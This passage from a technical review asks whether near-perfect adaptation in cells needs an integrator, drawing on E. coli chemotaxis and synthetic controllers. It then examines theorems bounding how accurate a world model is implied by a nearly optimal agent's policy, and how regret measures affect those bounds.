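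The requirement of 2N + 1 states no longer holds if small errors are allowed. Three states are enough to generate every mixture in the proof to within any chosen positive error, however large N is. Two of them form an oscillator that keeps time, and the third stores a number that gives a position on a long curve. Each point on the curve specifies the 2N + 1 coefficients of a mixture, and the curve passes close to every combination of coefficients the proof needs. As the allowed error shrinks, the curve must become longer and the output more sensitive to the stored number. A limit on this sensitivity would rule out the three-state design for small enough errors, much as a limit on gain rules out the memoryless controller.

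## Do living cells that adapt almost perfectly contain integrators?

In cell biology, adaptation means that a cell's output responds to a lasting change in its input and then returns towards its earlier level. For example, we notice a new odour on entering a room but soon stop noticing it, though it is still there. If the output returns exactly to its earlier level, Sontag's version of the internal model principle implies that the cell contains an integrator. However, *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them.

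A strong response followed by near-perfect adaptation shows that some component inside the cell has changed to offset the new input. But that component need not accumulate errors in the output, because a cell can also adapt by sensing the input and cancelling its effect directly.

### How E. coli adapts

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep going towards more attractant, a behaviour called chemotaxis. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling frequency returns to about its earlier value.

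Active receptors on the cell surface cause tumbling, and a receptor is less likely to be active when attractant binds to it. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and the enzyme CheB removes these groups. Barkai and Leibler proposed in 1997 that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If m is the number of methyl groups and A is the total activity, then

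m' = a − bA,

where a and b depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when A = a/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. Since m accumulates any difference between A and a/b, it is an integrator. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, analysed the mechanism in these terms.

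Changing the amount of either enzyme changes a/b, but the activity should still return to its new resting level after each stimulus. Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 with mutant bacteria in which they could set the amount of one chemotaxis protein at a time. Mello and Tu report in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis* that adaptation remained accurate over large changes. With 12 times the normal amount of CheB, the measured precision was 1.09, where 1 would be perfect. This is better evidence for an integrator than accurate adaptation in normal bacteria, because two opposing effects that balanced only by chance would probably not stay balanced after such a change.

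### When the receptors' rates do not match

The equation for m assumes that CheB treats all active receptors alike. Andrews and colleagues study a simplified model in which it removes methyl groups from active receptors at rate k₁ if they are free and k₂ if attractant is bound to them. Let m now be the number of methylated receptors, and let A₁ and A₂ be the numbers of active receptors that are free and bound. Then

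m' = a − k₁A₁ − k₂A₂.

Without attractant, the activity settles at a/k₁. With enough attractant to occupy every receptor, it settles at a/k₂. If k₂ is 10 per cent larger than k₁, the activity settles at most about 9 per cent below its original level.

The integrator also becomes leaky. Suppose that a fraction α₁ of free methylated receptors and a smaller fraction α₂ of bound ones are active. If something held the total activity at a/k₁, m would drift towards a fixed value at the rate

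(k₂ − k₁) × α₁α₂/(α₁ − α₂).

This leak vanishes as the two rates approach each other, consistent with the general approximate theorem. But it also depends on how strongly the attractant affects the receptors. If α₁ is 0.5, raising α₂ from 0.25 to 0.49 makes the leak 49 times as fast, although the adaptation error is at most 9 per cent in both cases. A cell that barely responds to a stimulus can therefore adapt to it well with a very poor integrator.

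Mello and Tu worked with a fuller model, which adapts perfectly if it meets six conditions. They broke five of these conditions one at a time, mostly starting from a single set of published reaction rates:

| Change to the model | Adaptation error |
|---|---|
| CheR or CheB (but not both) binds equally to active and inactive receptors | about 10–15% |
| Fully methylated receptors are one-eighth less active when bound | 6% |
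| The ratio of CheB's speed to CheR's doubles at one methylation step | up to about 25% |
| Receptors pass on phosphate groups, the next step in the signal, at a fixed rate | under 1% |
| The amount of CheR is up to four times its ideal value | under 2% |

Some of these errors are much larger for other reaction rates. For example, fourfold changes in CheR can cause errors above 50 per cent. Still, Mello and Tu found near-perfect adaptation over a much larger range of conditions than perfect adaptation, and argue that this is essential to explain why bacteria adapt so reliably.

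### Why growth makes an integrator leak

When a cell doubles in size, the concentration of each molecule in it halves unless the cell makes more of that molecule. *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) therefore concludes that any integrator built in a cell will leak, meaning that continual dilution gradually erases its record of past errors. An integrator can still correct a single dilution like any other disturbance. Ruoff, Agafonov and colleagues (2019), in *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations*, found that their model controllers return exactly to the set-point after a sudden, one-off change in volume.

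The resulting error is easy to derive. Suppose that a stimulus would shift the output by d, and that a stored molecule with concentration z reduces this shift by gz. The remaining error is y = d − gz. If the error produces the molecule at rate hy and growth dilutes it at rate δ, then

z' = hy − δz.

Once z has settled, z = hy/δ. Substituting this into y = d − gz gives

y = d × δ/(δ + gh).

The share of the stimulus's effect that remains is therefore ε = δ/(δ + gh). A bacterium that doubles every 30 minutes has a δ of 1.39 per hour. If gh is also 1.39 per hour, half of the effect remains. For only 1 per cent to remain, gh must be about 137 per hour.

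The error starts at d and approaches its final value at the rate r = δ + gh, so ε is the leak rate divided by the rate of adaptation. A cell can therefore reduce the error by slowing the leak or speeding up the controller.

### Two controllers built in bacteria

Briat, Gupta and Khammash introduced a design called antithetic integral feedback in 2016. It uses two kinds of molecule that inactivate each other in pairs. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ, and Z₁ raises the output x. The output in turn produces Z₂ at rate θx. Since each inactivation removes one molecule of each kind, it does not affect the difference between their amounts, which obeys

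(z₁ − z₂)' = μ − θx.

The difference is an integrator, and the output can settle only at μ/θ. With dilution at rate δ, the output settles instead at

x = μ/θ − δ(z₁ − z₂)/θ.

A disturbance that forces z₁ − z₂ to rise lowers the output further, and this further drop is an adaptation error, although a constant shortfall is not. For example, if the cell makes 100 molecules of Z₁ a minute and a disturbance raises the net loss to dilution from 2 to 5 a minute, the output falls by about 3 per cent.

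In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) built this controller in *E. coli* from two stable proteins. They disturbed it by switching on an enzyme that breaks down the regulated protein. The controller kept the output steady over a roughly threefold range of output levels, and errors appeared outside that range.

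They also proved an exact necessity theorem for cells whose reactions occur at random. If a controller can bring the average output of an arbitrary network exactly to its set-point despite uncertain reaction rates, it must contain a pair of species that annihilate each other. Without randomness, other designs can work too. The theorem does not strictly apply to the bacteria they built, because dilution prevents exact adaptation.

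Quasi-integral control, which Qian and Del Vecchio analysed in 2018, leaves the leak in place but makes the controller's reactions much faster than it. Huang, Qian and Del Vecchio (2018), in *A quasi-integral controller for adaptation of genetic modules to variable ribosome demand*, built such a controller from RNA. When a cell translates the regulated gene's messenger RNA into protein, it also makes a protein that triggers production of a small RNA. The small RNA binds to the messenger RNA, and the cell destroys both. If another gene takes up many of the cell's ribosomes, which carry out translation, the cell makes less small RNA, so more messenger RNA survives and compensates for the shortage of ribosomes.

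| Controller | Disturbance | Fall in output without feedback | Fall with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues | Breakdown of the regulated protein | Over 40% in most conditions | Virtually none |
| Huang and colleagues | Competition for ribosomes | 50% | Just over 5% |

Huang and colleagues' equations can be idealized by assuming that almost no small RNA is unpaired. In that version, if output falls by 5 per cent when the ribosome supply halves, then before the supply halves, pairing with small RNA must destroy messenger RNA 18 times as fast as ordinary decay does.

 

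Increasing the controller's gain improves adaptation without slowing that ordinary decay, so a controller can adapt almost perfectly without a long-lasting memory. A tolerant internal model theorem has to exclude such fast-leaking controllers by limiting gain.

Huang and colleagues could detect the leak by varying the gain. With a true integrator, the system would adapt perfectly at any gain that kept it stable. As they increased the gain, the share of output that survived the disturbance rose from about 60 to 90 per cent with a strong promoter (the DNA sequence that sets how often the cell copies a gene) and from about 50 to 75 per cent with a weaker one.

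### A search of 16,038 networks

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, searched all networks of three enzymes for ones that adapt. Enzyme A receives the input, C provides the output, and B can play any regulatory role. Each of the nine possible links, including links from an enzyme to itself, can be activating, inhibiting or absent. This gives 19,683 networks, of which 16,038 have a path from input to output. Ma and colleagues simulated each of these with 10,000 sets of reaction constants.

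In most simulations, they raised the input by 20 per cent. A simulation passed if the output first changed by more than 20 per cent and then settled within 2 per cent of its original level. Only about 0.01 per cent passed. They counted a network as robust if it passed with more than 10 of its 10,000 sets of constants, and 395 networks did.

All 395 networks contain at least one of two arrangements. Ma and colleagues assigned 166 to a feedback family, in which B acts as a buffer that integrates the output's error, as methylation does in *E. coli*. They assigned the other 229 to a feedforward family, in which A affects C directly and also through B, with opposite effects. If B's level is proportional to A's, the two effects cancel once B has caught up. The feedforward networks performed better in the simulations, but in 2009 Ma and colleagues knew of no clear natural example that adapted well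 this way.

### What the thresholds do to the list

The feedback networks integrate exactly only if the enzymes that act on B are completely saturated, so that they work at a constant speed however much B is available. Real enzymes only approach this limit. Their Michaelis constant K is the amount of target molecule at which they work at half speed, and a smaller K means they are closer to saturation. Suppose that a stimulus moves the active share of B from 40 to 60 per cent, and that both enzymes have the same K, measured as a fraction of the total amount of B. Ma and colleagues' equations then give:

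| K | Lasting change in output | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | No |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.17% | Yes |

The threshold is therefore a cut-off on a continuous scale. If it were zero, the list would almost certainly be empty. The list also depends on how many passes are required. One of the minimal networks that Ma and colleagues present as capable of adapting passed with only five sets of constants, too few to be included in the list of 395.

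Requiring a large initial response rules out controllers that keep the output steady through high gain alone, because their output hardly moves. It also means that some component other than the output must change, whatever the precision threshold. If the output's rate of change depended only on its own level and a constant input, the output could only rise or only fall, so it could not peak and return.

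The list also depends on the kind of reaction. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* describes a similar search of networks in which genes regulate one another, with a tenfold change in input and a maximum error of 0.005. Shi and Tang report in *Topologies for perfect adaptation in gene transcription* that feedback networks of this kind need B to promote its own production.

A simple equation suggests why. If B's production is proportional to its own level, then B' = B(q − δ), where q depends on the output. B can settle at a positive level only when q equals δ, which fixes the output's resting level whatever the stimulus. Constant dilution adds to δ, so it changes that resting level but does not prevent adaptation. This is an exception to the rule that growth makes a cell's integrator leak, although a change in growth rate would still shift the output.

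### From exact theorems to small errors

Ma and colleagues' analysis also yields a formula for the error after a small change in input. Write (X→Y) for the change in Y's net production rate per unit of X. The lasting change in output is proportional to |N|/|J|, where

N = (A→B)(B→C) − (B→B)(A→C)

and J is the determinant of the table of all nine effects, which feedback can make large. Perfect adaptation requires N = 0. In the feedback family both products are zero, because B has no direct effect on its own rate of change and so does not leak. In the feedforward family the products are equal and cancel.

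However, the error can be small either because N is small or because J is large. If J has a known upper limit and the input's effect on A has a known lower limit, N must shrink at least in proportion to the error, which gives a tolerant theorem with a linear rate. Without a limit on J, strong feedback can make the error small even if N is not.

In 2018, Araujo and Liotta extended the exact classification to networks of any size. They found that every network that adapts perfectly and robustly can be built from two classes of module, one based on feedback and one on feedforward. Gupta and Khammash later derived an internal model principle for networks whose output is unaffected by changes in almost all reaction rates. Both results concern exact adaptation, but more recent work also applies the two-family classification to approximate adaptation. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination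 in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) treats adaptation as a sign of negative feedback, incoherent feedforward or both, and describes the chemotaxis response as near-perfect.

### Telling feedback from feedforward

In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle state that for a large class of systems, robust perfect adaptation is equivalent to integral feedback. Feedforward networks are compatible with this result because an integrator can be a mathematical feature of a system without being a separate part of it.

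Consider a feedforward cell in which a component b follows the stimulus d and cancels most of its effect:

y = d − (1 − ε)b, with b' = r(d − b).

After a lasting stimulus, y starts at d and falls at rate r to εd, exactly as in the leaky feedback controller. The two respond identically to every other stimulus too, if both start at rest. Solving the first equation for d and substituting it into the second gives

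b' = ry − εrb.

Written this way, b is a leaky integrator of the output with leak rate εr, even though no reaction leads from the output to b. Experiments that vary only the stimulus therefore cannot distinguish the two designs.

Disturbing the output directly can distinguish feedback from feedforward. A disturbance that would otherwise shift the output by p shifts it by only εp under feedback control, but by the full p in the feedforward cell. Aoki and colleagues did this kind of test by breaking down the regulated protein itself. If the test indicates feedback and the simple leaky model fits, the leak rate can be calculated from the speed of adaptation and the remaining error. For example, a cell that adapts with a time constant of 2 minutes and a remaining error of 1 per cent has a memory with a time constant of 200 minutes.

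The known reactions in *E. coli* chemotaxis, together with experiments that altered protein levels, make a good case that the cell contains an approximate integrator. When a cell's internal reactions are unknown, a strong response followed by a near-perfect return to baseline is evidence only that some component tracks the stimulus. Further experiments are needed to determine whether that component is part of a feedback loop and how long it retains what it has stored.

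## How accurate a world model does a nearly optimal agent's policy contain?

A thermostat or a bacterium performs one task, so its behaviour reveals little about its environment beyond what that task requires. The behaviour of an agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more. Richens and colleagues' procedure estimates transition probabilities from an agent's choices. It works even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but the goals must then be about ten times as deep for the same accuracy.

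### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The probability that a given action takes the agent from one state to another never changes, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered list of such sub-goals, and its goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the list. A goal may also include alternatives, and its depth is then that of the longest alternative. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

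The agent's policy is deterministic and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, is at most δ for every goal up to depth n.

### Reading a probability from a series of bets

Suppose an outsider wants to know the probability P that a robot keeps hold of a cup when it tries to pick one up. The outsider can give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

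- press the green button, then try to pick up a cup N times and succeed at most k times;
- press the red button, then try N times and succeed more than k times.

The opening action is one sub-goal, and each of the N attempts adds two more, one for making the attempt and one for its outcome, so the goal has depth 2N + 1.

Pressing a button commits the robot to one alternative, so the outsider doesn't need to watch what it does next. The number of successes, X, is distributed like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The robot's best possible chance of achieving its goal is Pr(X ≤ k) after pressing green and Pr(X > k) after pressing red.

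With 50 tries and P = 0.5, red is almost certain to succeed when k is 10, and green when k is 40. The outsider raises k one step at a time and records k*, the smallest k at which the robot presses green. An optimal robot switches at the median of X, which is within 1 of the mean, NP, so k*/N is within 1/N of P.

A nearly optimal robot may switch a little early or late. Because it pressed green at k*, its failure rate implies that

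Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) Pr(X > k*).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so Pr(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The robot pressed red at the previous step, so by the same reasoning, the same bound holds for Pr(X ≥ k*). Therefore k* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution.

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality makes this precise. The probability that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the mean. If k* is t standard deviations from the mean, then t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives

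|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof needs the failure rate to hold only for the goals in this series, a tiny share of all goals of depth n.

### How much the bound allows

At a depth of 101, the outsider can ask about 50 tries. For P = 0.5, the bound gives the errors in the middle column:

| Failure rate δ | Error allowed by the bound | Error compatible with a switch at k* = 25 |
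|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated directly from the binomial probabilities. Chebyshev's inequality is looser because it holds for every distribution. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper result for small δ and large n, where the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n.

Even a failure rate of 90 per cent leaves the agent little freedom, because a bad bet on many tries almost always loses. With 5,000 tries and P = 0.5, the chance of more than 2,600 successes is about 0.2 per cent, so a robot that pressed red at k = 2,600 would have a failure rate of 99.8 per cent. For any fixed δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as the depth grows.

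At a fixed depth, however, the error does not shrink to zero as δ does. An optimal robot with 50 tries makes the same choices for every P between about 0.49 and 0.51, so no one can tell from those choices where in that range P lies.

The bound is weakest, relative to P, for rare transitions. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the allowed error at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times P. Fifty tries will probably include no successes, so green is the better bet for every k. The same is true for any P below about 0.014. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited depth or sometimes fail may not need to learn about rare transitions.

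This may understate what such agents must know, since the proof uses only bets about one transition at a time. If the environment also contains a fair coin, a goal of depth 41 can offer a choice between one rare success and 20 heads in a row. The rare success is about 1,000 times as likely, so an agent that treated it as impossible would choose the coin and succeed only about a thousandth as often as an optimal agent.

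### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if all its goals are of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They proved that even if a myopic agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for these goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

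The result holds even when no two actions are exactly tied. If we change any environment so that 99.9 per cent of the time the next state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, whatever the agent does, and otherwise the actions work as before, the differences between actions become 1,000 times smaller. Their ranking stays the same, so the same policy is still optimal. Since we can choose any distribution, each transition probability can take almost any value.

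A myopic agent only ranks actions against each other. In the either-or goals, the robot instead uses one action, pressing a button, to bet on the outcome of another. Even with a single try (depth 3), an optimal robot's bet reveals whether P is above or below one half.

### An experiment with agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each goal was a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

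All the agents had a worst-case failure rate of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered their environment fairly well. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Richens and colleagues also found that the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

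A small mistake about a probability can cause almost total failure on this kind of goal. Suppose P is 0.5 but an agent acts as if it were 0.52. It will then prefer 300 successes in a row to 270 failures in a row, although the run of failures is about a billion times as likely, so its failure rate for that goal is practically 1.

The agents in this experiment built a model from their experience and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, because with the deepest goals the error fell about fivefold as experience grew twentyfold, close to the 4.5-fold fall expected from sampling error alone.

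### Agents that choose at random

The theorem's assumption that the agent is deterministic matters. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the buttons succeeds half the time, whatever P is, so its failure rate is never above one half. Yet we can learn nothing about P from its choices, while we can learn something from those of a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.9.

Cifuentes proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that any failure rate below one half is enough. If one alternative's chance of success exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)), the agent must choose it more than half the time. For δ = 0.1, this applies whenever the better alternative has a chance above about 55.6 per cent. The outsider looks for the point where the agent starts to favour green, and the resulting estimate is within

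√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

of P, where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). In this formula N is the number of tries, so the agent must be competent at depth 2N + 1. L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. To find the agent's choice probabilities from its behaviour, the outsider may also have to repeat each question many times.

The limit of one half comes from using goals with two alternatives. With three, an agent that chose at random would have a failure rate of about two-thirds whenever one alternative was almost certain and the others almost impossible. Goals with three alternatives might therefore reveal something about a half-optimal agent.

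Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, and in doing so makes clear that success at the goals depends only on how well the agent bets. The goals have no deadline, so after the opening action an agent can wander at random and still eventually complete its N tries. An agent that navigates very well but bets poorly on frequencies would not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

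### Simpler goals

The goal "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" permits an enormous number of sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that an outsider can estimate P using goals that permit only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. An optimal agent chooses the successes if P^r is larger than (1 − P)^s. By fixing s at N and varying r, the outsider can find the ratio of ln(1 − P) to ln P to within 1/N and calculate P from it.

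The error is of order (log N)/N, which shrinks faster than 1/√N. For optimal agents, reaching this error requires a depth of 2N + 1. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes's proof uses runs up to three times as long, so it requires a depth of 6N + 1.

A small failure rate has little effect on these choices. If P is 0.5, 49 successes in a row are twice as likely as 50 failures in a row, so an agent with a failure rate below one half must choose the successes. For the same reason, it must choose 50 failures over 51 successes. If an agent with δ = 0.1 makes both choices, P must be within about 0.004 of 0.5, even though these goals have a depth of only about 100.

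The general guarantee is much weaker at that depth because it must hold for every value of P. For an optimal agent and N = 50, it allows an error of 0.16, while Richens and colleagues' bound allows 0.071 at P = 0.5. The general guarantee is tighter only beyond a depth of about 1,400.

### Can one failure rate hold at every depth?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent at all goals. If an agent is 5 per cent less likely than an optimal agent to achieve a goal, it is only about a tenth as likely to achieve it 45 times in a row. They use this argument to prove that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent's failure rate will exceed δ at some depth.

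Their proof covers only deterministic policies that depend on the goal and the current state, not on past events. Such policies fail for the simpler reason that a goal of depth 2 can require different actions in the same state at different times, which an agent without memory of the past cannot do. Richens and colleagues' agents have this memory. One of them could fall 5 per cent short on a single goal and be optimal for all others, and its failure rate would then be 0.05 at every depth.

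For agents that consistently misjudge a probability, however, the objection is sound, and it follows from Richens and colleagues' own bound. If an agent's choices at depth n give an estimate that is wrong by e, then

1 − δ ≤ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)e²).

If an agent's choices always imply an estimate of 0.52 for a probability that is actually 0.5, its failure rate at depth 10,001 must be at least 87.5 per cent.

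### Bounds for single transitions

Lu and colleagues therefore ask only that the agent be competent at a series of goals about one transition. Each goal is a choice between exactly r successes in N tries and exactly r + 1. For an optimal agent, the point where it switches from the larger number to the smaller places P in one of N + 1 equal intervals between 0 and 1, so the midpoint is wrong by at most 1/(2(N + 1)). If the failure rate is δ, which must be below one half, the error is at most

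1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The second term does not depend on N, so deeper goals cannot remove it. With 5,000 tries and P = 0.5, exactly 2,601 successes are only 8 per cent less likely than exactly 2,600. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can therefore make the wrong choice here, whereas the choice between "at most 2,600" and "more than 2,600" would be obvious. (Nayebi's bound for agents with a low average regret also has a term that depth does not remove.)

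Comparing the bounds requires care with the letter n. In Richens and colleagues' formula it is the goal depth. Lu and colleagues' main text also calls it the depth, but in their proof n is the number of tries. They then put the same n into both formulas, which makes the older bound look about 1.4 times as large as it should. At equal depths and with P = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Depth | Failure rate | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, for randomizing agents | Lu and colleagues |
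|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.0093 | 0.031 |
| 10,001 | 0.2 | 0.0079 | 0.010 | 0.084 |

Lu and colleagues' bound is tighter than Richens and colleagues' at low failure rates and moderate depths. With P = 0.5, Richens and colleagues' bound becomes tighter at a depth of about 490 if the failure rate is 0.1, and at about 77,000 if it is 0.01.

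### Certification with the answer in hand

Lu and colleagues use an algorithm to decide which transitions the bound applies to. The algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, computes the range of probabilities compatible with the agent's choices, and certifies the transition if the true probability lies in that range. It can therefore be used to audit an agent when a simulator or good data are available, but not to discover unknown facts about the environment.

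The experiments used agents that planned with incomplete models of a 20-state environment. With 100 tries and δ = 0.01, the bound averaged 0.0067, but only 7.3 per cent of the transitions were certified. With δ = 0.1, 29.2 per cent were certified. The certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, largely because the algorithm rejects transitions where the agent's choices conflict with the truth. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach objects at uncertified ones.

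*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also limits its conclusion to part of the environment. It concludes that if an agent plans well, to a high depth, over the actions its situation affords, then its policy encodes a partial world model whose error decays exponentially.

### Is an error of order 1/n the best possible?

Lu and colleagues argue that no method could improve on the 1/n term in their upper bound. They consider an agent that does badly on every goal in some set. Any model of the environment in which the same policy would do well on those goals must be wrong about some transition by at least order 1/n. But the upper bound is for agents that are competent in the true environment. A competent agent's policy already does well in the true model, which has no error, so the argument gives no minimum error for such an agent.

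For these particular goals, a counting argument limits the accuracy of the estimate. With N goals, the agent can switch at only N + 1 places, so only N + 1 estimates are possible. For some values of P, even the closest estimate is off by at least 1/(2(N + 1)).

An agent that is optimal for all goals of the same depth reveals P far more precisely. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of successes and failures in 50 tries, and the outsider can assign any set of them to the green button and the rest to the red one. If P is near one half, moving one sequence from green to red shifts the switching point by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so an exactly optimal agent's choices could reveal P to about 15 decimal places. An agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent could ignore such distinctions, because the two alternatives are almost equally likely.

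### What value estimates add

Many agents store both a policy and estimates of the value of each action in each state. An action's value is the total reward expected to follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that these estimates can also determine a world model.

In the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the probability-weighted average, over the possible next states, of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Each goal therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown transition probabilities. If the environment is random, the agent needs at least as many goals as there are states, and the goals must differ enough for the equations to have a unique solution. If each action has only one possible result, a single typical goal is enough, because the outsider only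 has to find the next state whose value matches.

Letcher and colleagues also bound the error when the value estimates are only approximate. Small errors in these values can cause larger errors in the calculated probabilities. For example, if the two possible next states are worth 1 and 0.9, an action that leads to the better one with probability P is worth 0.9 + 0.1P, so an error of 0.01 in that value changes the calculated P by 0.1. The errors in the probabilities are smaller when the goals give the next states very different values.

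In Letcher and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on only four goals in a simulated arm-reaching task encoded an accurate model of how the arm moves. The training goals concerned only the arm's position, but policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were also nearly optimal for goals about its speed. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its model was 0.98. These agents started without an explicit model, so the results are better evidence than Richens and colleagues' experiment that training on goals can produce one. However, extracting the model requires access to the agent's value estimates as well as its behaviour.

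## How does the measure of performance decide what structure is forced?

We can't infer anything about the internal structure of an agent that is within 1 per cent of optimal unless we know how its performance is measured. A gap of 0.01 can require the agent to have an accurate model under one measure and require no particular structure under another.

### Worst case or average

Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally important goals. It is optimal for 999 of them and always fails the other. Its average regret is 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible.

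An average regret of 0.001 means that at most one goal in 500 can have regret above one half. But the bad goals may all concern the same part of the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. If the goals cover these pairs evenly, an agent that knows nothing about one of them can still have an average regret of 0.01 or less.

A theorem that assumes only low average regret can therefore limit a world model's average error, but not its error for each transition. Richens and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern: the agents failed completely on some goals, yet the average error in the recovered model was small. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* also assumes good performance over a distribution of tasks and derives a typical error that shrinks as one over the square root of the depth.

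Worst-case bounds imply more than average-case bounds but are harder to establish. Testing an agent on randomly chosen goals can estimate its average regret, but it can't rule out complete failure on an untested goal.

### Difference or ratio

An agent's shortfall from the best policy can be measured as a difference, V* − V, or a ratio, 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best policy's. The choice matters most for goals that even the best policy rarely achieves. If a goal has 50 sub-goals and the best policy succeeds at each independently with probability 0.9, its chance of achieving them all is about 0.005. An agent that always fails falls short by a difference of only about 0.005, so allowing a difference of 0.01 forces no structure. Allowing a ratio of 0.01 requires the agent to succeed at least 99% as often as the best policy.

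Regret measured as a difference therefore fails to capture how well an agent does on most long goals, which reveal the most about its world model. But the ratio is hard to measure. Telling a success chance of 0.00495 from one of 0.005 would take millions of trials.

The choice between the ratio and the difference matters little for the goals "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". The probabilities of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half, and the ratio is between one and two times the difference.

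Neither measure penalizes rare disasters heavily. If the best policy crashes a drone once in 10,000 flights and an agent crashes it once in 100, the difference and the ratio are both about 0.01, even though the agent crashes 100 times as often. An agent could meet either standard without knowing about the hazard that causes most of its crashes.

### From regret to wrong bets

Nayebi's results rest on a lemma about a choice between two actions. Suppose the better action succeeds with probability u and the worse one with probability v, and the agent takes the worse one with probability w. Its chance of success is u − w(u − v), so its regret, as a ratio, is

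w × (u − v)/u.

For a bet with margin m, (u − v)/u equals 4m/(1 + 2m), and dividing a known regret by this gives the probability of a wrong bet. For a regret of 0.05:

| Probability of the event | Margin | Most often the agent can bet wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | No limit |
| 55% | 0.05 | 27.5% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 5.3% |

The limit disappears for all margins below about 0.013.

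The lemma is much stronger for a deterministic agent, which makes the wrong bet either always or never. At a margin of 0.25, its regret is either zero or two-thirds, so if its regret is below two-thirds, it must make the right bet.

When the 0.05 is an average over many bets, the limit also depends on how many of the bets have a clear answer. If half have margins of at least 0.25, the agent bets wrongly on at most 15 per cent of that half. If only one in 20 has such a margin, the same calculation gives 150 per cent, so it sets no limit.

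Even perfect bets of this kind reveal only whether an event is more or less likely than not. An agent bets on an event with a 60 per cent chance just as it bets on one with a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi therefore also considers bets that pit the event against a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent faces K lotteries with evenly spaced chances and its average regret is δ̄, its choices give an estimate of the event's probability whose mean squared error is at most

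2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

The root-mean-square error thus shrinks as the square root of the regret. With 100 lotteries, it is at most 0.32 for a regret of 0.05 and 0.10 for a regret of 0.005. The square root arises because an agent that misjudges a probability by e has an average loss of about e²/2. It chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance lies within e of the true probability, and it loses little each time.

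### A bound for agents with low average regret

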